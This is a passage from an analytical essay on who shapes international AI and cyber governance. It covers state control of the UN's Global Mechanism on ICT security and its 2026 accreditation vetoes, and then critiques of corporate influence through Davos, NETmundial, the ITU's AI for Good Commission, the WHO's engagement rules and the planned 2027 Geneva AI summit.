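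Developers also have a conflict of interest. When a developer says that a proposed safety test would take a year, it may be right, but it would also have to pay for the test, and officials can't easily tell whether its claim reflects expertise or self-interest. Governments can still draw on what companies know without letting them draft the rules, as legislatures do when they question witnesses and then write the law without them. Mauritius took a similar position at a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, its delegation wanted companies and academics to contribute, but with safeguards against conflicts of interest and full respect for states' decision-making role.

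Russia and China add a security argument. At the same session, the Russian diplomat Alexander Radovitsky said the largest technology companies present themselves as neutral while working as contractors for armed forces and intelligence services. China's delegate made a similar complaint about one country's use of its technology companies, without naming the country. The Russian newspaper Kommersant took it to be the United States in its account of the session, *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). Both governments have obvious reasons to make this argument, but a cloud company with large military contracts is hardly a disinterested adviser on rules for military cyber operations.

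### Who decides in existing AI agreements

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that states have not given up control, even though most international work on AI is presented as open to many stakeholders. Natorski, a researcher at Maastricht University, drew on public documents, some anonymous interviews, and direct observation of UN debates, the AI for Good summits in Geneva and the military AI summits up to mid-2025.

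The study follows agreements from agenda-setting through negotiation to implementation and finds governments in charge throughout. Experts from governments, companies, unions and universities drafted an input paper for the AI recommendation that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Committees of governments then reworked the paper and adopted the result, while the South Korean chair steered the discussion toward a text that the United States could accept. Companies and civil society took part in the early work on the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, but the states negotiated behind closed doors at the most sensitive stage. The United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal negotiating positions in public.

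Natorski concludes that outsiders typically take part in consultations and cannot get past the governments that act as gatekeepers. This seems formally right, but the method could hardly have produced a different answer, because the study examines agreements among states, which states sign by definition. These agreements also cannot show where a government's position came from. If a developer persuades a ministry before the talks begin, the record will show only the ministry's view. Natorski accepts that companies and experts may influence states indirectly, and leaves the question to later research.

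### An equal voice or control of the process

Governments that call for a "state-led" process do not all want the same thing. In a submission on the Global Digital Compact, quoted by Natorski, China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, asked for a process led by states, with "full and equal participation of all States, especially developing countries". These are separate demands, since a government could want an equal voice for every country and still welcome outside experts to the discussions.

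Many small states hold that position. At the July 2026 cyber session, Kiribati accepted that negotiation and decisions belong to states, but objected to the exclusion of outside organisations because it has few specialists of its own and depends on partners for advice. New Zealand made the same point, citing its size and distance from other countries. Malawi, Mauritius and the Philippines also spoke in favour of outside expertise. A state-led body is valuable to these countries because it gives them a seat, and experts help them use it.

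Russia cares more about who controls the process. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that when the new UN cyber body met in March 2026 to organise its work, Russia insisted that it be completely intergovernmental and take every decision by consensus. Natorski finds that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus have consistently opposed General Assembly resolutions on AI, and that Russia and Iran tried to obstruct the negotiation of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. They preferred to leave AI regulation to each state.

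China also defends sovereignty, but it is much more active. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, which passed without a vote. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, treats countries as the only actors in international cooperation on AI and stresses their equality. At the July session, according to Kommersant, China's delegate criticised Western countries for discussing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI models in a narrow circle. A small state could make the same complaint, but China has leading AI developers of its own. It probably also expects to find more allies at the UN than at a meeting where a Western government chooses the guests.

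### The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security

The UN's cyber talks show the drawbacks of giving states control over who takes part. The talks now take place in the Global Mechanism on information and communications technology (ICT) security, which is separate from the Global Dialogue on AI. They cover how states should behave in cyberspace, including how international law applies there and how to help countries with weak defences.

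Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998. Six successive groups of selected government experts met between 2004 and 2021, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. From 2019 a working group open to every state also met, because the General Assembly had adopted rival American and Russian resolutions. States eventually agreed on a single permanent body that decides by consensus. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 7 Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), a history by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the negotiations that led to this choice. The permanent body held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

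Only states negotiate and decide in the Global Mechanism, but when they designed it they promised, by consensus, to engage companies, non-governmental organisations and academics in a "systematic, sustained and substantive manner". The accreditation rule they adopted at the same time made that promise easy to obstruct.

An organisation that wants to attend the annual plenary applies to the UN secretariat, which circulates the application to every member state. Under the non-objection rule, the application succeeds unless at least one state objects in writing before the deadline. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) explain in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that a rejected organisation has no formal appeal and that the objecting state need not give a reason, since the rules ask it to tell the chair the general basis of its objection only "on a voluntary basis". The chair may consult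 the objecting states for up to three months but cannot overrule them.

In 2026 organisations had from 7 to 30 April to apply, and states had until 20 May to object. States blocked 50 of the 92 applicants. The Netherlands and Chile both gave the total as 92, while the EU's speaker in July put it at 70, but the blocked organisations were a majority on either count. Russia alone objected to 43, including universities, think tanks, security companies and civil society groups from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. Britain said that six of the organisations on Russia's list had been accredited to the previous working group. Canada said that no recent UN discussion of cybersecurity had seen so many objections.

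The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, approached all eight objecting states and offered them alternatives, including a conversation with the organisations concerned. On 20 July she told the plenary that the states had reaffirmed their objections and that she had not been able to add any accreditations.

More than 20 delegations then discussed the matter. Most criticised the objections, and several named Russia. Switzerland pointed out that non-governmental groups had gained access to these talks partly because Russia had proposed the earlier working group.

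Russia replied that the rules give every state the right to refuse any organisation. It said the organisations it had blocked could not contribute impartially because they made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyberattacks or spread propaganda against particular countries. Nicaragua supported this reasoning. Poland cited a research centre at the University of Łódź that studies international law in cyberspace, and said the centre does neither. Estonia said that criticising a state's conduct is not propaganda, and that a state may rebut its critics but should not use accreditation to silence them.

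Estonia had also used the rule, on behalf of the EU's members, to block Positive Technologies, a Russian security company. In a published explanation, Estonia said that the company's group holds a licence from Russia's security service, the FSB, that the company has supported the FSB as a client, and that the group is under EU sanctions. Russia complained in turn that Russian organisations had been rejected.

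The EU's objection rests on much the same worry as Radovitsky's complaint about technology companies that work for intelligence services, so the two sides agree on more than they admit. A rule for excluding such companies is defensible, but the July debate exposed a procedure that lets one state exclude 43 organisations and justify this in a few sentences covering all of them. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which more than 30 organisations and experts signed, cites against this the Mechanism's founding text, which encourages states to use the non-objection rule "judiciously, bearing in mind the spirit of inclusivity". But a state that ignores this encouragement faces no consequence except criticism.

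### What the absent organisations would have added

Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that the excluded organisations mostly run or defend the systems under discussion. They include teams that respond when a hospital's computers go down, and companies that may detect an attack before any government does. Excluding them hurts poorer governments most, because those governments have few other ways to reach such experts. Hakmeh and Kaspar have a stake in the issue, since states blocked the organisations they both work with. However, Kiribati and New Zealand, which had no accreditation of their own at stake, made the same argument.

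The session did hear from some outside experts. On 22 July it held a segment for accredited organisations, which the United Nations also transcribed. Fourteen asked to speak, and each had four minutes. They included ICANN, Chatham House, Access Now and FIRST, an association of incident response teams with 874 members in 118 countries. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations said that binding treaties would work better than voluntary norms. Some organisations also spoke later in the week, after the states had finished.

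Four minutes of speaking time is not much, and a seat in the plenary may have been worth less than the dispute suggests. Tan and Ang, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, were accredited to the previous working group. They recall in *Unpacking the Upcoming Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) that the group recorded their input but that many states were absent when outsiders spoke. A blocked organisation can still submit papers, hold events nearby and brief friendly delegations, but it cannot hear the debate from inside the room and respond while delegations are still forming their positions. For an organisation without a friendly government or an office in New York, that loss may matter far more than the speaking time.

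Wider access could bring in mostly Western organisations. The American delegate defended outside participation partly by saying that private Western companies had created cyberspace and that they championed free expression. This would not have reassured a government that already saw outside organisations as extra Western voices. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), an analysis by the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, warns that most of the expertise will come from well-funded organisations based in Europe and North America unless others get help to take part. It recommends building up expertise elsewhere, and having states pay for this instead of leaving the cost to donors.

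According to the same analysis, states can have equal seats without an equal ability to use them. A delegation with full legal membership may take little part in practice because it lacks the interpretation to follow a technical discussion or enough people to cover two groups.

### The thematic groups

The Global Mechanism also has two dedicated thematic groups, which are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), the first group, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss new threats to critical infrastructure. The second, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the basic capacities countries need to protect it.

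Most of the delegations that criticised the objections say the non-objection rule does not apply to the groups, because they are informal. Britain cited a precedent from May 2024, when organisations without accreditation attended an informal meeting of the previous working group. The groups' mandates, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provide for the participation of "technical experts and other stakeholders". On this reading, all 50 blocked organisations may take part in December.

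Iran, China and Cuba disagree. Iran argues that the agreed rules make no distinction between the plenary and the groups, and that only accredited organisations should brief them. China said that states will take the groups' results seriously only if the groups follow the plenary's procedures, and that otherwise the groups will turn into a workshop or a side event. China's argument has some merit, because any state can reject the groups' recommendations in the plenary, and a state that distrusts how the groups worked could use that as an excuse. But the groups exist to bring in technical knowledge, and they would struggle to do that if Russia's 43 objections applied to them too.

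The July session left accreditation unresolved, and UNIDIR still lists it as needing further discussion. López went ahead with preparations, proposing topics at the end of August, setting up a pool of experts in September and sending out guiding questions on 16 November. States nominate the experts, so governments still choose who gives the formal briefings. If the groups let blocked organisations attend and speak in December, that will set a precedent until 2030, when a review conference can change the arrangements.

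### A parallel process for experts

Tan and Ang propose avoiding the dispute by having experts meet separately, work through difficult technical and legal questions at length, and send consolidated reports to the Global Mechanism's main meetings. They describe this as a track 2 process, meaning unofficial talks among experts, without officials. It could become track 1.5, with officials taking part in a private capacity, if interested states wished to join. No state could veto a participant, because the UN would not accredit anyone, and delegations would get a single readable report instead of a string of short speeches.

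Tan and Ang first presented the idea at the last session of the previous working group. They say the response was positive but the plan still needs support from governments or international organisations. Whoever pays for the talks will probably have a say in who attends them. If Western governments fund the group, Russia could dismiss even an excellent report without reading it.

Timing is the other weakness. Hakmeh and Kaspar warn that advice has less effect once a text has taken shape, and the organisers of a separate process have to guess months ahead what states will be negotiating. Such a process would work best on subjects that change slowly, such as how a particular rule of international law applies to attacks on hospitals, and would be much less useful to a delegation that needs an answer about a new paragraph the same day.

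### When every state must agree

Excluding outsiders has not made it easy for states to agree. At the organisational session in March 2026, they failed to adopt an agenda for July. They also argued over whether the chair could appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted every member state to approve the appointments, while the EU and the United States, among others, supported the chair. López consulted widely and then made the appointments herself. States finally adopted the agenda on the first morning of the July session, after four months of talks about its wording.

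As the session closed, López, who also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI, promised to preserve consensus but warned that it could not become "an endless negotiation over every word" of a first proposal, according to the United Nations transcript. She said there was not enough time for that before December.

Consensus has produced results, though. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the session that states had regularly reached agreement on cybersecurity even when relations between them were bad. The previous working group adopted four annual reports by consensus after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also set up a directory of officials for governments to contact about a cyber incident. These results are useful, but no government objected to them strongly.

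States disagree on the harder question of whether to make binding rules, so keeping decisions with them may not produce law. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), which covers the session from the Russian side, reports that Russia stressed the need for legally binding agreements. According to Kommersant, most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary norms. So the governments most hostile to outside organisations favour a treaty that many of the governments that welcome those organisations do not want. Tan and Ang expect progress on law and norms to be "painfully incremental, if any".

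States do not have to decide by consensus. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, and the Global Mechanism follows the Assembly's rules of procedure except that its members chose to decide everything by consensus. They did so because a majority could otherwise adopt rules on cyber operations against the votes of the United States, China or Russia, which have some of the strongest cyber forces and would feel free to ignore those rules. Consensus keeps these governments involved, but it also lets each of them block any decision it dislikes.

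### Technical standards

Formal international work on technical standards is still making progress. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, publishes standards that it calls Recommendations. One, developed with two other standards bodies, is H.264, a format used for much of the world's digital video. Since 2001 the ITU has had a fast procedure for technical texts. When a study group agrees that a draft is ready, the ITU posts it for four weeks of comments and approves it if nobody raises a substantive point. Texts that affect regulation or policy go through a slower procedure, in which the ITU formally consults its member states.

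Standards advance partly because they are voluntary. A government that dislikes one can decline to use it, so it has less reason to fight over the text than over a treaty. But a standard can become compulsory later, when a country writes it into law or a public buyer requires it in a contract. This is most likely in countries with few engineers to write their own standards, which gives whoever drafts the text some influence over those countries.

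Chinese companies and ministries take a prominent part in the ITU's work, and a Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, was the agency's secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. Chinese companies have helped to draft standards on video surveillance and facial recognition. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed that the ITU work on "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and many internet engineers objected that it would duplicate existing work and could give states more control over networks, and the ITU did not take it up. This suggests that a proposal that looks political can fail even when it goes through technical procedures.

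AI standards could easily run into the same trouble. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations told the July session that it was developing tests of whether language models treat international affairs neutrally, and suggested them as a basis for standard evaluations, according to the United Nations transcript. Engineers who can agree on how to compress a video are unlikely to agree on what a neutral answer about Ukraine would be.

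The ITU's success is also an uncomfortable example for people who want to keep companies out of the drafting. Although states control the agency, much of the text in its technical standards comes from engineers whose employers will later sell the equipment.

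## Why critics say forums favour companies

Critics of multi-stakeholder forums think companies have gained a role in questions where their involvement does much more harm than it does in technical work. Few people object, for example, when companies' engineers help to draft a video compression standard. The critics argue that whoever pays for and convenes a forum chooses the guests and the agenda, and that calling everyone a "stakeholder" hides the difference between a government's public duty and a company's private interest.

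### The argument about corporate capture

The sociologist Harris Gleckman has developed this argument for more than a decade. He used to run the New York office of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and has published much of his work with the Transnational Institute, an Amsterdam-based network of activist scholars. *Multi-stakeholder governance* (Gleckman, 2016) criticises the Global Redesign Initiative, a World Economic Forum project that began in 2009. Over 18 months, 40 councils of executives, academics, officials and campaigners contributed to a 600-page report on how to run world affairs. The report proposed a system in which agreements between governments would be "a core, but not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component".

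Gleckman was most troubled that nobody had to approve this plan. Any group of companies, governments and charities that agreed on how to handle a problem could begin, and the UN could recognise the results later or leave the group to continue on its own. He accepts that companies may advise governments, but objects when a group takes over the problem itself.

On this account, capture begins with the choice of members. According to *Multistakeholderism* (Gleckman, 2023), the founders of such a group select the other members, and can pick willing officials, cooperative scholars and campaigners who get on well with industry. They mostly don't invite people who would oppose the sponsor or suffer from the outcome. The group can then reach a sincere consensus and present it as agreement among everyone concerned.

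A forum's founders also define the problem it discusses. One theme of the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 was the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. According to a summary by IMA, a body for independent publishers, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute argued that treating the gap as a shortage of investment draws attention away from the few firms that own the computing power and the models. Poor countries would then close the gap by becoming those firms' customers. But states set up the Dialogue, so governments can evidently also frame a problem in a way that suits companies.

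Gleckman objects to the word "stakeholder" because it covers both states and everyone else. Diplomats used to treat states as "duty bearers", which made the decisions, while others gave advice. He counted 22 uses of "stakeholder" and three of "citizen" in the final statement of a 2022 UN development meeting. In a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Where is the debate about democracy and multi-stakeholder governance?*, he calls such vocabulary a "linguistic cloak" for people who want to give companies a permanent role in setting global policy.

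Some of his examples are weaker than others. He says that Sustainable Energy for All, a partnership hosted by UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, dropped the word "affordable" from the UN's goal of affordable, reliable and sustainable energy. But Ban launched the initiative in 2011, four years before states adopted that goal, so it may not have deliberately cut the word. Food policy offers broader evidence. *A qualitative analysis of multistakeholder initiatives in the global food system* (2024) notes that case studies have documented unequal power and corporate capture in individual initiatives, but that nobody had yet assessed the field as a whole.

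The critics also disagree about the remedy. Gleckman wants states to regain the central role, and the South Centre, which co-published his 2023 paper, is an organisation of developing-country governments. Many digital rights groups want a more balanced forum instead, because they fear that states alone would shut them out. That fear looks reasonable, since states shut 50 organisations out of the UN's cyber talks. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) opposed using the Dialogue for negotiations between governments, on the grounds that this would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN.

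### Who attended Davos in 2026

The World Economic Forum expected close to 3,000 participants at its annual meeting in January 2026. News Ghana's *Record 400 World Leaders to Attend Davos Annual Meeting 2026* (2026) reports that these would include around 1,700 business leaders, 400 senior politicians and close to 200 people from civil society.

Business leaders took about 57 percent of the 3,000 places, politicians 13 percent and civil society 7 percent. There were eight or nine business leaders for every person from civil society. The remaining 23 percent, roughly 700 people, presumably included academics, artists and less senior officials.

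Even 7 percent may be too high, because the 200 counted as civil society may include the heads of universities and think tanks, who are mentioned in the same sentence. These figures were also announced before the meeting. In its closing statement, *Annual Meeting 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum counted close to 830 top chief executives and chairs, slightly fewer than the 850 it had announced.

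The percentages make it hard to describe Davos as a balanced gathering of interests, and they fit its origin as a business meeting that politicians later joined. They do not show that companies got what they wanted, or that they all wanted the same thing. An AI developer and a bank that buys its models would probably disagree about who should pay when a model makes a mistake. A head count also gives the chief executive of Nvidia the same weight as a little-known manager, and leaves out who spoke. Meredith Whittaker, for example, who runs the non-profit messaging service Signal and often criticises large technology companies, was due to take part in a town hall on AI and ethics. There is also no agreed figure for a fair share.

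### What companies pay and what they get

Current fees are hard to establish, but prices from 2011 show how companies paid more for greater access. According to Taipei Times' *What's the price tag to be a Davos Man?* (2011), basic membership and one ticket cost a company $71,000 and gave access to the general sessions. An executive who also wanted to attend private sessions with others from the same industry needed a package costing about $156,000. Bringing a colleague required a higher level of membership, which cost $263,000 plus the price of two tickets. The top level, strategic partner, cost $527,000 a year. In 2014 the Forum raised its annual fees by a fifth, bringing the top fee to 600,000 Swiss francs.

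Lake (2026), in *Inside Davos' pricey power club*, draws on earlier disclosures by the Forum and academic studies to put annual fees at between $75,000 and $758,000. She says badges cost up to $35,000 each. The top fee is probably still the 600,000 francs charged in 2014, which was worth about $758,000 in January 2026, and only looks higher because the dollar has fallen. The badge price also looks like a conversion from francs. Swissinfo's *Davos entourages will face 10-fold price increase next year* (2024), a republished Financial Times report, gives 27,000 francs for a full badge, or about $34,000 in January 2026.

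According to the same report, the Forum has 120 strategic partners. If each paid 600,000 francs a year, the Forum would receive 72 million francs from them annually, not including badge sales.

Lake says that companies that pay more get more visibility and better access to senior officials, including places on panels, in closed round tables and in small moderated discussions. This is good evidence that money buys access at Davos, though it does not show that any official changed a policy afterwards. The fees also help cover the costs of guests who attend free, who included activists and political leaders, according to an older account in Business Insider. Without corporate money, Davos might have even fewer campaigners.

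For 2025 the Forum planned to let sponsors stream and advertise up to ten of their own panels in its app for 45,000 francs. Its staff would check that the panels fitted its mission and keep them separate from the official programme. A spokesperson said the Forum provided these services at cost. Sponsors themselves do not always feel in charge. An executive at one large sponsor said the changes as a whole felt "like a cash grab".

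### The houses

Much of the week takes place outside the official programme, in "houses", the chalets, hotels and other premises that companies and countries rent for their own panels and dinners. In January 2026 Big Technology's *Davos Dispatch*, a technology newsletter, described a walk of a few minutes that passed houses for the AI developers Anthropic, Writer and Mistral. The dispatch was written beside a multi-storey "AI House", and the newsletter was recording its own interviews at the house of the chip company Qualcomm.

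The company that rents a house decides who speaks there and who gets in. It does not have to invite critics or follow the World Economic Forum's guest list.

USA House was the base for President Trump's delegation and hosted four days of events on AI, digital assets and defence. The State Department recognised it as the country's official headquarters in Davos. Microsoft and the consulting firm McKinsey each paid up to $1 million to sponsor it, according to Lake. Both companies have large interests in federal policy. They may have gained only goodwill from sponsoring the place where the US government received its visitors, but hardly any rights organisation could have afforded to do the same.

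In McKinsey's *What is Davos?*, one of the firm's consultants says the week is "never about a session" and often about chance meetings around the sessions. If so, the official attendance figures miss some of the most useful contacts, and a fairer guest list would not change the houses where companies host their own events.

### The NETmundial Initiative

In April 2014, after Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American surveillance, Brazil hosted a conference on internet governance called NETmundial. It drew 1,480 people from 97 countries, and most participants accepted its non-binding principles. That November, ICANN, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and the World Economic Forum launched a body to put the principles into practice and borrowed the conference's name for it.

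The organisers promised an open platform where anyone with an internet problem could look for partners and money. They also planned a 25-member council with five permanent seats, keeping three for themselves and intending the other two for the internet's technical organisations and the Internet Governance Forum. Critics compared the arrangement to the UN Security Council.

The plan met resistance from technical bodies, digital rights campaigners and business groups. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open internet standards, and the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical work on the internet, refused to join. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had already called the plan closed and top-down. NetChoice, a lobby group for internet companies, wanted ICANN to give up its leading role, and the International Chamber of Commerce's internet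 policy group sent a long list of questions.

The organisers cancelled the council's first meeting, planned for January 2015, just before Davos. They dropped the idea of permanent seats and promised to support the Internet Governance Forum instead of competing with it. But at a working meeting at Stanford University that March, they turned observers away and told them to watch online. A public consultation on the draft rules brought 23 responses, most of them highly critical. The council held its inaugural meeting in São Paulo in June 2015, with 23 of its 25 seats filled.

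ICANN and the World Economic Forum had each contributed $200,000 to the initiative before withdrawing in 2016. Its mandate ended that July, and its main product was an online map of internet policy problems and possible solutions.

Critics can fairly cite the permanent seats as proof that conveners will favour themselves if they can. "Corporate capture" is a less accurate description, because only one of the three organisers was a business-funded forum and business groups were among the opponents. The plan failed because the organisers needed the support of established internet bodies, which could refuse it. AI has fewer organisations with such standing, so a convener who overreached there might find it easier to continue.

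### The UN's partnership with the World Economic Forum

On 13 June 2019 the UN and the World Economic Forum signed a Strategic Partnership Framework to speed up progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that states had adopted for 2030. The framework covered six areas, including climate change, health and digital cooperation, and provided for closer contact between the two organisations' leaders and staff. Secretary-General António Guterres signed it without a vote in the General Assembly.

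That September more than 400 civil society organisations and 40 international networks asked Guterres to end the agreement. They called it a form of corporate capture and argued that it would weaken the role of states and permanently associate the UN with companies whose main business had caused or worsened some of the crises the UN was trying to solve. The Transnational Institute expressed a similar fear in the title of its interview with Gleckman, *The UN is being turned into a public-private partnership*.

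The agreement gave companies no vote or seat in any UN body, so "turned into" is too strong. It did give the Forum, and indirectly the companies that fund it, a standing channel to UN leaders. A small campaign group has to apply for accreditation and wait to reach the same officials. The agreement was three months old when the protesters wrote, so they could only predict harm. A causal link between a conversation at Davos and a UN decision would also have been difficult to prove.

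Guterres kept the partnership and spoke at Davos the following January. The protesters far outnumbered the internet organisations that had caused the NETmundial Initiative to fail, but the UN and the Forum did not need the protesters' cooperation.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched its commission on AI in early July 2026. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists all 44 founding members. Judging by their job titles, 28 come from business, including the head of the mobile operators' trade association. The rest are three heads of state, five ministers, six people from international organisations and two from non-profit foundations.

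| | Davos 2026 | AI for Good Global Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Business | About 1,700 (57%) | 28 (64%) |
| Politicians | About 400 (13%) | 8 (18%) |
| Civil society | Close to 200 (7%) | 2 from foundations (5%) |
| Others | About 700 (23%) | 6 from international organisations (14%) |

A UN agency has assembled a commission with a larger share of business people than Davos. Four of the commission's members, including Benioff, are also trustees of the World Economic Forum.

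Reports that the commission has no civil society members are nearly right. Its two members from foundations are Jesper Brodin, who chairs a group of business leaders called the B Team and advises the IKEA Foundation, and Eric Salobir, a priest who heads the Human Technology Foundation. Salobir might count as civil society under a broad definition, but no member comes from a rights organisation, a trade union or a university. The ITU nevertheless says on the commission's website that the commission brings together government, business, civil society and international institutions.

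More than 45 organisations and experts protested in an open letter published by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law (*Calling for meaningful civil society participation*, 2026). They say the commission is hard to reconcile with the inclusive principles that the ITU itself has promoted for more than 20 years, but they do not reject multi-stakeholder governance.

The commission's remit supports the critics' argument. The ITU's *Strategic Overview* says the commission will consider how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development, and how reliance on AI might affect young people's judgment and learning. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google will discuss the concentration of computing power, and their companies stand to lose a great deal if governments break it up. Sonia Livingstone, a London School of Economics professor who studies children's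 safety online, signed the letter and is not a member of the commission. She told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI.

The commission cannot make rules, and its membership may do little harm if it sticks to subjects like those of the Broadband Commission, on which the ITU modelled it. The Broadband Commission has promoted internet access since 2010, and the need for wider access is much less contentious than the market power of AI companies. If governments come to treat the new commission as a source of neutral advice on competition or child safety, the critics will have a strong case. The ITU's *About the Commission* says new members are set to join, so the commission could still correct the balance.

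### Who can hold the organisers to account

The World Economic Forum's leadership troubles are a related problem. Klaus Schwab resigned as chairman in April 2025, and whistleblowers made allegations about finances and working conditions. That August, the board reported that law firms it had hired to investigate had found no material wrongdoing by Schwab. His interim successor, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, also left, and the board appointed the current co-chairs. Børge Brende resigned as president in February 2026 over his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

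Public pressure evidently had some effect, and no one has shown that these affairs influenced the Forum's work on technology. But the board investigated its own founder and then chose its own leaders. Swiss authorities supervise the Forum as a foundation, while the dozens of governments that send ministers to Davos had no formal say and had to rely on the goodwill of a private board. In a UN agency, member states elect the head and can demand an explanation, though they may do this badly.

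### Companies lobby in private too

Defenders of forums reply that companies do not need Davos to influence governments. They can hire lobbyists, pay for research and telephone a minister, usually without campaigners present. Gleckman concedes much of this. He describes how companies first worked through their home governments and trade associations, then began to address UN meetings directly around the Earth Summit of 1992. He says these channels remain open and multi-stakeholder groups have added another. In *Multistakeholderism*, an article for the civil society network CIVICUS, he adds that large firms already control much of economic life through their ordinary decisions about products, pay and technology.

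Closing a forum would leave most corporate influence in place, and might remove the one setting where somebody could contradict an executive in front of a minister. This is a fair defence of an open meeting like the Internet Governance Forum, but a much weaker one of a closed round table at Davos or a dinner in a company's house, where the conversation is about as private as a telephone call. Governments could easily improve matters by publishing a list of the companies their ministers met during the week of the forum.

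Kristina Daugirdas, a law professor at the University of Michigan, replies in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private organisations take part in global governance only while states allow it, and that states often reassert control. For instance, professional accounting associations set up a private board to write financial reporting standards, which more than 100 countries had adopted by 2010. Critics complained that the board included nobody from outside commerce, and governments gained control of a new body set up to monitor the board.

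Daugirdas's argument works well for UN agencies, where states can change the rules. It works less well for the World Economic Forum, because a government that dislikes the guest list can do little except not attend. She also warns that it is easier to show that private organisations are present than to measure their effect, and this applies equally to the critics' attendance figures.

### The World Health Organization's rules

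The World Health Organization (WHO) has one of the most developed sets of safeguards, the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. Developing countries led the campaign for it, and states adopted it in 2016. By 2012, as Daugirdas recounts, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation had become the WHO's second-largest contributor, after the United States. The foundation, not the member states, chose which projects nearly all of its money funded.

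WHO staff first classify each outside organisation as a non-governmental organisation, a business, a philanthropic foundation or an academic institution. They look at who controls it as well as what it calls itself, so trade associations count as businesses, as do charities that are not independent of the companies behind them. This directly addresses Gleckman's complaint about a single label for everyone.

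The staff then examine the organisation's funding and interests, and weigh the risks of working with it. A public register lists those the WHO deals with. The WHO refuses to work with tobacco or arms companies. It also generally refuses money for a project from a company with a direct commercial interest in the result, except when the project is to develop medical products.

The ITU does not have to follow these rules. If it followed them, it would publish each company's interests beside its representative's name and ask who funds the two foundations. It could not let Nvidia pay for a study of who owns the world's AI chips, though Nvidia's chief executive might still join the discussion.

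Gleckman would consider going further and banning companies from global policymaking, as the tobacco treaty tries to do with cigarette makers. That treaty is a poor model for AI because developers hold information about their models that regulators cannot easily get elsewhere, whereas health officials can learn about smoking without the tobacco industry. His 2023 proposals suit AI better. They would require forums that claim to serve UN goals to register their members, terms of reference and accounts, and to disclose conflicts of interest.

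An obvious weakness of the WHO's rules is that its staff have to judge donors whose money they need. The framework also did not stop donors from choosing which projects to pay for. Safeguards like these expose an interest and block the crudest ways of paying for a result, but the organisation still depends on its donors.

### The Swiss promise for 2027

Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The government had counted on sponsorship since at least June 2025, when it said it expected the summit to cause no additional public cost.

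The promise is welcome, but the announcement names no one who will check it and does not mention invitations or seats on panels, which sponsors usually get at Davos. The promise also covers only money. Digitalswitzerland, an association that brings together business, science and public bodies, is an official partner of the summit. It is coordinating a national AI action plan, which its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* describes as the central Swiss contribution. The plan will propose ways to speed up the responsible adoption of AI, and companies can help write it without giving the summit any money.

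Outsiders could test the promise if the Swiss government published the sponsors' names, the amounts they gave and what they received in return, along with early drafts of the agenda. The government could also do without sponsors. The main event should cost about 6 million francs, roughly what ten strategic partners pay the World Economic Forum in a year, and the government can easily afford that.

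## Does a seat at a forum bring influence over decisions?

Executives and some campaigners will attend Switzerland's 2027 summit even if the country keeps sponsors' money away from it. What they gain depends on what they can do there. An organisation may only hear the debate and meet officials. It may also speak, shape the agenda by choosing or changing the subjects, or change the final text (the declaration, pledge or summary that officials take home and cite).

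Evidence gets scarcer across these four levels. Organisers often publish attendance figures and usually name the speakers, but they rarely explain how they chose the agenda and hardly ever release drafts.

Not everyone has to pass through the levels in order. A company can change a summit's declaration without sending anyone if it persuades a ministry in the months beforehand. Speaking at the summit doesn't guarantee influence, and a campaigner can appear on several panels without changing the declaration.

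### Companies and civil society at the AI summits

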